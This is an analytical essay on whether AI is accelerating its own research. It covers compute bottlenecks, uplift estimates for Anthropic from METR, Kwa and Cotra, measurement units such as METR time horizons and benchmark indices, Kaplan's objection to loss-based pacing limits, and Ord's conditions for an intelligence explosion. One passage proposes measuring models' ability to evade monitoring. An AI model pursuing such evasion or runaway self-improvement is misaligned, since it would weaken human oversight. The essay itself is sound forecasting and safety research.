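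Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, labour can replace compute fairly easily. The other version assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Under that assumption, laboratories need both labour and compute, and a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

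The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments are good enough. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. More efficient software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But if the models that need testing grow just as quickly, the laboratory can run no more experiments than before.

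Some evidence suggests that small experiments miss important improvements. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many advances in algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues accept this finding and offer two possible explanations. Better algorithms may need more compute, or researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

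Spending more on AI labour also yields limited gains at present. METR compared how well people and AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns on human work declined much less. This is only one task, and better models may keep making progress at higher levels of spending.

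Tadepalli's simulation includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments and training runs. A shortage of that compute could prevent an explosion even in the 49% of cases that met both conditions.

### Finding out which side of the line we are on

This is in theory the sharpest definition of recursive self-improvement, because it has an exact threshold and does not depend on whether people are still involved or how impressive the models are. But nobody can yet say whether AI research is above or below that threshold. Chan and colleagues write that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it, but their source is a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

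Watching progress for another year might not help much. In the worked example, the second doubling takes 5.2 months on one side of the line and 6.9 months on the other. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the doubling time for training efficiency at eight months, with a 95% interval from five to 14, which includes both figures. Staff and compute are also growing, so even a clear acceleration, such as the one METR found at Anthropic, could come partly from that growth rather than from the feedback loop.

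Companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no public data on that last share, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

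The best evidence on the compute dispute would come from randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

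## Choosing the level: task, researcher, company, industry or economy

How much AI speeds up AI research depends on how large a piece of the work is measured. The figures for Anthropic in 2026 range from 52-fold for one program to about twofold for the company's models, and all of them could be correct. An *uplift* (the factor by which AI speeds up a stated piece of work) therefore means little without its *level of description* (the size of the unit it refers to).

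| Level | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 52 times | The speed of a training program before and after Claude rewrote it |
| Task | 1.8 times | The time people needed for the same result with an older and a newer model |
| Researcher | 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day in 2024 and in mid-2026 |
| Researcher | 12 times | Employees' impression of their own speed without and with AI |
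| Researcher | 10 times | Researchers' speed without and with AI, inferred from the company's pace |
| Company | 2.5 to 3 times | The rate of algorithmic progress before and after the acceleration |
| Company | 1.9 times | The yearly rise in a benchmark index before and after the acceleration |
| Company | 1.4 times | The same rise, when the analysis includes all developers' models |

The company figures compare growth rates. If a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on an index and now gain 30, its pace has doubled. Its models are not twice as good, though, and its staff may have had to become far more than twice as fast to double the pace.

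### One task

The 52-fold figure comes from the test in which each new Claude model speeds up a small training program. It measures how much faster the finished program runs and doesn't measure how much time Claude saved anyone. If programs like this one used 10% of a laboratory's computing time, running them 52 times as fast would let the same computers do only 1.1 times as much work.

Success rates have a similar limitation. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier, but someone still has to find out which tasks it failed.

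METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that measured people's time directly. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the newer model caused the difference. But both groups had AI, so the figure leaves out any speedup Opus 4.6 gave over working without AI, and a script's running time is much easier to judge than most research.

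### One researcher

The eightfold rise in merged code covers an engineer's whole working day, including time spent on tasks where AI didn't help. Anthropic reports that output per person stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

Kwa (2026), in a note for METR with which some colleagues disagree, worked out what this implies for everything a researcher produces, code or not. The simplest version is one line:

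U = M^β

- **U** is the uplift for the researcher's whole output.
- **M** is the increase in code output, here 8.
- **β** is the share of working time that coding took before AI. Kwa uses 0.5.

The result is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2.

This is more than Amdahl's law allows, since making half of the work instantaneous can at most double the pace. But Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of code. If that were true, engineers who finished twice as many projects would have needed at most twice as much code. They merged eight times as much, so if they spend their time sensibly, the extra code must have had some value.

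The estimate barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, engineers spend most of the time they save on other things. An eightfold rise in code output then requires an hour of coding to yield about 23 times as much as before, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, engineers spend 95% of their time on it, so an hour needs to yield only 4.2 times as much, and the uplift is 3.07. The two effects almost cancel by coincidence, because the main correction to the formula is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e² (about 7.4), close to the value of 8 used here.

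The choice of β matters much more. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The uplift is 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if it is 0.7. An eightfold rise in code implies more than a twofold uplift only if coding used to take more than a third of the working day.

The new code may also be worth less per line. If AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote a roughly estimated 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for that as well reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Some of the code is barely useful, such as a web page showing the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's own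 central estimate is about 2.5.

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, they voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their work, and the average answer was about 12-fold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. That caution is justified, because developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier, more formal Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

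It is also unclear what employees mean by "12 times faster". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict measure for such claims, called "serial labor acceleration". A fourfold acceleration means that the company would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Someone who finishes a day's coding in 40 minutes may truthfully report a 12-fold speed-up without coming close to a 12-fold serial labor acceleration.

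### The company

METR's November assessment measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method in detail. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR saw the scores of unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

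The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers possible errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look larger.

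A few new models can also make a single jump look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a one-time gain from Anthropic's new Mythos models, followed by a return to its old pace. The unreleased models make this explanation much less plausible, and including recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well.

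METR combined the index with other evidence, much of it confidential. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Whether the models improved as much at open-ended work is uncertain, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

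METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration still under way in October 2026. One researcher said they were trying many more ideas because AI had removed the day or two it used to take to implement each one. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

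Readers cannot check most of this. METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can check little of the evidence for that finding.

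Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its tests were saturating. METR saw the private version of the company's report, which gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

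The rest of the disagreement is about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's two figures into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Crediting AI with 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives that result, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Crediting it with 80% of the additional pace gives 1.8.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and METR's finding about training compute does not rule out such purchases. In his equation, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs double, progress doubles and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80% came from both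 inputs growing together in this way, labour's part would be 44%.

Whether to count compute bought because of AI as part of AI's contribution depends on the question. An estimate of what would happen if Anthropic lost its AI tools tomorrow should exclude it, because the company would still have the chips. But there is reason to include it in a study of the whole feedback loop, including the company's spending.

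### From the company's pace to its researchers' speed

Cotra works backwards from the company's pace to the uplift its researchers must be getting. She takes three steps:

1. **From capabilities to algorithms.** If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the acceleration in effective compute. If they used to provide half of the growth, their rate must triple to double the total. If they used to provide two-thirds, it must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra therefore estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
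2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then requires four to nine times the labour.
3. **From the first months to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold.

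A hypothetical example shows how much the last step could matter. Suppose research effort, counting labour and experiments together, had to grow 1.5-fold every year to keep algorithms improving at the old pace. Tripling that pace would use up ideas three times as fast, so effort would have to grow 1.5³-fold, or about 3.4-fold, every year to sustain it. If hiring and chips still provided only the usual 1.5-fold growth, AI would have to provide a further 2.25-fold increase each year.

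The next table starts from one version of Cotra's first two steps and changes one assumption at a time. It does not yet account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption | Required rate of algorithmic progress | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities improve twice as fast, algorithms used to provide half of the growth, and labour and experiment compute matter equally | 3 times | 9 times |
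| Capabilities improve only 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Capabilities improve 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI causes only 80% of the additional pace | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| Algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the growth | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Tadepalli's equation | 3 times | 7.4 times |
| Labour has an exponent of only one-third | 3 times | 27 times |
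| Experiment compute is also twice what the old trend would have provided | 3 times | 4.5 times |

Cotra is surprised by how closely her tenfold estimate matches the 12-fold figure from employees. The match is weak evidence, because plausible assumptions would put her estimate anywhere from about threefold to 27-fold, and the employees' figure comes from little more than an informal poll.

Kwa's equation provides another check. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and they now produce eight times as much code, a tenfold uplift requires the rest of their work to be 12.5 times as productive. Even if code output had reached 20 times its old level by October, the other work would still have to be five times as productive. A fivefold gain seems like a lot for meetings, planning and interpreting results. Either AI has become much more useful outside coding since the spring, or one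 of Cotra's assumptions is too demanding.

Cotra's "tenfold" has the same strict meaning as Redwood Research's serial labor acceleration. She compares it to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

The arithmetic also explains how Anthropic could say publicly in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace, even though its staff reported a fourfold gain in output. With the exponent of 0.55, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes the company's research only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

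### The industry

METR's estimate for Anthropic falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Both explanations concern how well the index measures Anthropic, so the 1.4 is better understood as a lower estimate for Anthropic than as the acceleration of the whole industry.

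A company can also speed up without the industry doing so. If Anthropic hires a competitor's best researchers, its pace rises and the competitor's falls. A company's figures alone don't show whether its gain came at a competitor's expense or added to overall progress.

At the industry level, Epoch AI compared several curves with the history of four capability measures. Progress accelerated on three of the measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon, apparently because of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

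In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist used the industry's history to question the usual explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. He or she pointed out that the best score of any company began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, mostly because of OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as before. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough in 2024. A year later, Anthropic may simply have had the same gain from training reasoning models on a large scale.

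This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's guess that AI now causes 80% of the acceleration, but the reasons for that guess are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's new pace should hold roughly steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but the pace could keep rising if each new model gives researchers a larger uplift.

### Discoveries outside AI

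If AI has made research much faster, the speedup might be visible in other fields too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records of discoveries up to August and looked for changes in their pace around January 2026.

The clearest change was in computer security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by August 5, 2026. AI had demonstrably found 18 of the 39. Microsoft was reporting vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, rising by 10% in one database in the first half of 2026, while all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attacks can come months or years after a discovery, so it is too early to tell whether the new discoveries matter less or attackers have just not used them yet.

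METR found some acceleration in mathematics but thought it was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no increase in results per paper and no fall in errors in theorems since 2022. Authors produced more, mostly by working in larger groups.

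METR also looked at well-known lists of open problems. By August 2026, AI had helped solve three of the problems that year, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, but METR considered this only weak evidence of acceleration.

METR's most puzzling result was in algorithms, the field closest to AI research. By August it had found no clear acceleration in any of the seven long-running records it followed, which included the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train NanoGPT. METR had expected acceleration because researchers reported in January that a simple model had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost.

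METR suggests several reasons why fields differ: people may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, AI may be better at some kinds of problem than others, and laboratories may keep improvements to AI algorithms secret. If laboratories do keep them secret, the public record is least informative about the discoveries that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

### The economy

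The revenue of AI companies is a first sign of how much their progress is worth to people outside them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth looks super-exponential largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, was becoming a larger part of the total.

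Suppose one company has annual revenue of $9 billion, growing 3.5-fold a year, while another has $1 billion, growing tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The total can never grow faster than tenfold a year unless one of them does. A rising growth rate for an industry is therefore not enough to show that improvement is feeding on itself anywhere within it.

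Revenue also differs from economic output. Todd thinks prices probably understate the value of AI to customers, because competition from free models keeps prices down. On the other hand, some of the money customers spend on AI would otherwise have gone to other products. And while the industry is small, even very fast growth in its sales barely raises the growth of the economy. If AI companies' sales were 0.2% of a country's output and grew fivefold in a year, they would add at most 0.8 percentage points to its growth. Starting from 2%, the same growth would add up to 8 points. The laboratories' research could accelerate for years before economic growth came near the 20 or 30% that Nordhaus and Davidson had in mind.

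## Choosing the unit and the time scale

Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating depends on the unit used to measure it. A company's revenue, its models' test scores and the pace of its research can all rise in the same year, but the same progress can look steady in one unit and explosive in another. The time scale matters too, since a trend fitted to one year of data may differ greatly from one fitted to ten.

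### One chess program on three scales

The Elo rating, the usual measure of strength in chess, depends only on who beats whom. If we ignore draws, a player rated *d* points above an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year.

| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
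|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The program improves linearly in rating points and exponentially in odds, which grow by 78% a year. Its chance of winning rises by 14 percentage points in the first year but only 6 in the fourth, so its progress is slowing on that scale.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord responds to some papers that contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so programs whose ratings rise linearly have improved exponentially by that measure. It is often unclear which scale is more natural, or whether either is.

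Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI capability has this problem. To say that progress is speeding up, we need an *interval scale*, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. To say that a model is twice as good, we also need a true zero. With existing measures, we can usually tell which of two models is better, but not by how much. Even in chess, where the best programs now never lose to a human, few people would call them infinitely better players.

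### What survives a change of unit

Suppose a measure of AI capability is 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million in four successive years. It grows super-exponentially, rising tenfold, then a hundredfold, then ten-thousandfold. The base-10 logarithms of these numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which grow exponentially. The base-2 logarithms of those are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which grow linearly. Anyone who says that AI is improving super-exponentially therefore has to specify the unit.

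*Singular growth*, which reaches infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model, is less sensitive to the unit. For example, a quantity that becomes infinite at the end of the year might reach 10 when 90% of the year has passed, 100 at 99%, and 1,000 at 99.9%. Its logarithm is only 1, 2 and 3 at those moments, but it also becomes infinite at the end of the year.

Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If one of them reaches infinity on some date, the other does so on the same date. A measure and its logarithm are similar, so we can ask whether growth is singular without first choosing between them.

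Some measures are not similar, however. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. Suppose a model does one-hour tasks and gets 90% of them right, so it averages ten hours between failures. If its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month, the time between failures is 20 hours after five months, 50 after eight and 100 after nine. After ten months it is infinite, though accuracy has risen at a constant rate to 100%, which may be difficult but is not impossible.

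Physicists call an infinity of this kind a *coordinate singularity*. It comes from how they measure something and disappears when they measure it differently. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, had one at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing infinite happens there. A curve that rises towards infinity in one unit is therefore not enough to show that intelligence is exploding.

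### METR's time horizon

Many claims about the speed of AI progress now rely on METR's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it on the grounds that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
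2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people time *t*, the agent's predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^α), where α determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks.
4. The value of *h* that fits best is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent is usually several times faster at tasks it can do. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the horizon doesn't show that the agent can do every two-hour job. The times come from people who were new to the material. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than newcomers at tasks taken from METR's code, so the same task could count as one hour or ten, depending on who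 is timed.

Ord compares the time horizon to the time between failures. A model with an infinite horizon could do tasks of the tested kind at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience. Another model might also do the same tasks with far less compute.

The exponential shape of the METR graph also depends partly on the unit. Lewis found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises almost linearly with the percentage of METR's tasks it completes, with about six percentage points for each doubling of the horizon. The same results therefore form a fairly straight line when plotted as test scores and a steep exponential when plotted as time horizons. Lewis's explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady progress through harder tasks looks exponential when we measure it in hours.

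Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If a minute always represented the same amount of capability, this single update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which is an odd conclusion. Lewis concedes that the example is a little unfair, since the estimates are uncertain and the jump is smaller if one requires 80% success. Hours also have a practical meaning that test scores lack, because people sell their work by the hour.

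Even doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

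A horizon on test tasks also does not translate directly into one for a company's own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about internal use with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam found that the gap was widening, whereas a constant ratio would have meant the same growth rate in both settings.

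### The strongest models are the hardest to measure

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days. The uncertainty about this model's horizon was therefore far larger than the expected difference between it and the next model.

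The model could already complete nearly all of the tasks. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how much time people would need for them. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it then extended the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

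According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. In one task, they designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

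These tasks are closer to the work people still do in the research loop, but they are harder to use as a unit of measurement. A program can check whether code runs, and METR can time how long a person takes to write it. But whether an evaluation is useful depends on the opinion of the researchers who would use it, and it isn't obvious how to combine that opinion with coding results in a single number of hours.

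### Benchmark indices and effective compute

An index that combines many benchmarks is less dependent on any one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- **C** is the model's capability.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty.
- **α** is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability.

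Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores together. Lewis objects that the S-curve determines how far apart the models are. For example, a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 50% to 73% each count as one unit of α(C − D). Other curves could fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. The index gives a reasonable ranking, but equal steps on it need not be equal steps in capability.

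This matters for claims of acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Lewis suggests that the two results may share a flaw, even though they seem to confirm each other. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. These benchmarks concentrated on mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, and separated similar models more sharply than older ones had. METR's longer tasks probably also separate models more sharply than its shortest ones do. Steady progress could then look like acceleration once models reached these tests.

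Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive, and better reasoning is an improvement whatever its effect on the graphs. But Epoch AI also warned that the measures on which it found acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and laboratories can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

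An index can also hide acceleration that is obvious in another unit. If Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.065 points for each 1% gain in algorithms holds at every level, a rise of 15 points on Epoch's index requires about ten times the effective compute, and 30 points requires about a hundred times. If a company's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30, its pace on the index has doubled, while its annual growth in effective compute has risen from about tenfold to about a hundredfold.

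Effective compute has a true zero, so doubling it has a definite meaning. But it measures the inputs to training rather than the abilities of the resulting model. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current methods work in every field, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. If so, effective compute could grow without limit while a model remained worse than people at work that nobody knows how to score.

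### Kaplan's objection to using a single number

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another unit, *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

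Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not measure what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the essay, gives Kaplan's figures, with capability measured on Anthropic's index, AECI.

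| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored more than 15 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but came third. The same pattern appears, on a smaller scale, in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. If we had used loss to judge whether progress was accelerating in this period, we would have missed much of the progress.

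Kaplan has two other objections to using loss as a limit. A company could change its measured loss by rearranging its training or altering the format of the test. It might also shift its effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems right, although several imperfect measures can disagree, and someone then has to decide which to believe. Another problem with loss is that each company measures it on its own code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the curves fall but not the losses themselves.

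### How long one trip around the loop takes

The *generation time* is how long it takes for an improvement in AI to help produce the next one. Ord points out that it varies enormously, because AI can contribute to its own improvement in many ways:

- **Seconds.** An agent can rewrite its scaffolding and use the new version immediately.
- **Months.** If a model finds a better way to pretrain models, the benefit arrives only with a successor model.
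- **Decades.** Engineers with AI assistance might develop a replacement for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips. New factories would have to produce those chips before any AI could run on them.

The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Ord expects an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffolding around the same model to make some progress and then stall. Loops that improve the model or its chips can produce larger gains but take longer.

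Release dates are a poor guide to generation time. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but a company can start work on one model long before it releases the previous one. Generation time runs from when researchers can first use a model to when they can first use a later model that their work with it helped produce. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report this interval.

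### Why a fixed generation time rules out infinity

The idea-production equation treats research as a continuous flow, in which every gain helps immediately. The simplest example of such a flow that ends in infinity is

dA/dt = A²

If A starts at 2, going from 2 to 4 takes a quarter of a unit of time, from 4 to 8 an eighth, and from 8 to 16 a sixteenth. The times add up to ¼ + ⅛ + 1⁄16 + … = ½. The exact solution is A = 2 / (1 − 2*t*), which is infinite at *t* = 0.5.

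Now suppose that gains arrive only at the end of each trip around the loop, and that a trip takes one unit of time. Each new value is the old one plus its square:

- Start: 2
- After one trip: 2 + 2² = 6
- After two trips: 6 + 6² = 42
- After three trips: 42 + 42² = 1,806

This is still very fast growth, and the next value is over three million. But at time 0.5, when the continuous model has reached infinity, the stepwise model is still at 2. With shorter steps, A still stays finite at every date. At ten trips per unit of time, it is about 8.2 at time 0.5.

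If each trip takes a fixed time, only finitely many trips can happen before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, so their total is finite. This remains true if trips get faster but never take less than some minimum time, such as a day or a second.

Watching the *doubling time* instead makes this easy to miss. In the stepwise example, A triples on the first trip, rises sevenfold on the second and 43-fold on the third. The doubling times are 0.63, 0.36 and 0.18 units and keep falling towards zero, even though every trip still takes one unit. Growth with shrinking doubling times is super-exponential, but it won't necessarily become singular.

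### Ord's two conditions

For growth in steps, Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if it meets two conditions. T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are how long each successive trip takes.

- **The Zeno condition.** T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must have a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains from successive trips must add up to infinity, so that A eventually passes every level.

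Yudkowsky's example of programs that double their own computing speed meets both conditions, because infinitely many doublings fit into four years. With infinitely many trips, the gains don't have to grow. Adding one point per trip is enough, and so are gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, which also have an infinite sum. But no gain per trip, however large, can compensate for trips that don't shorten quickly enough.

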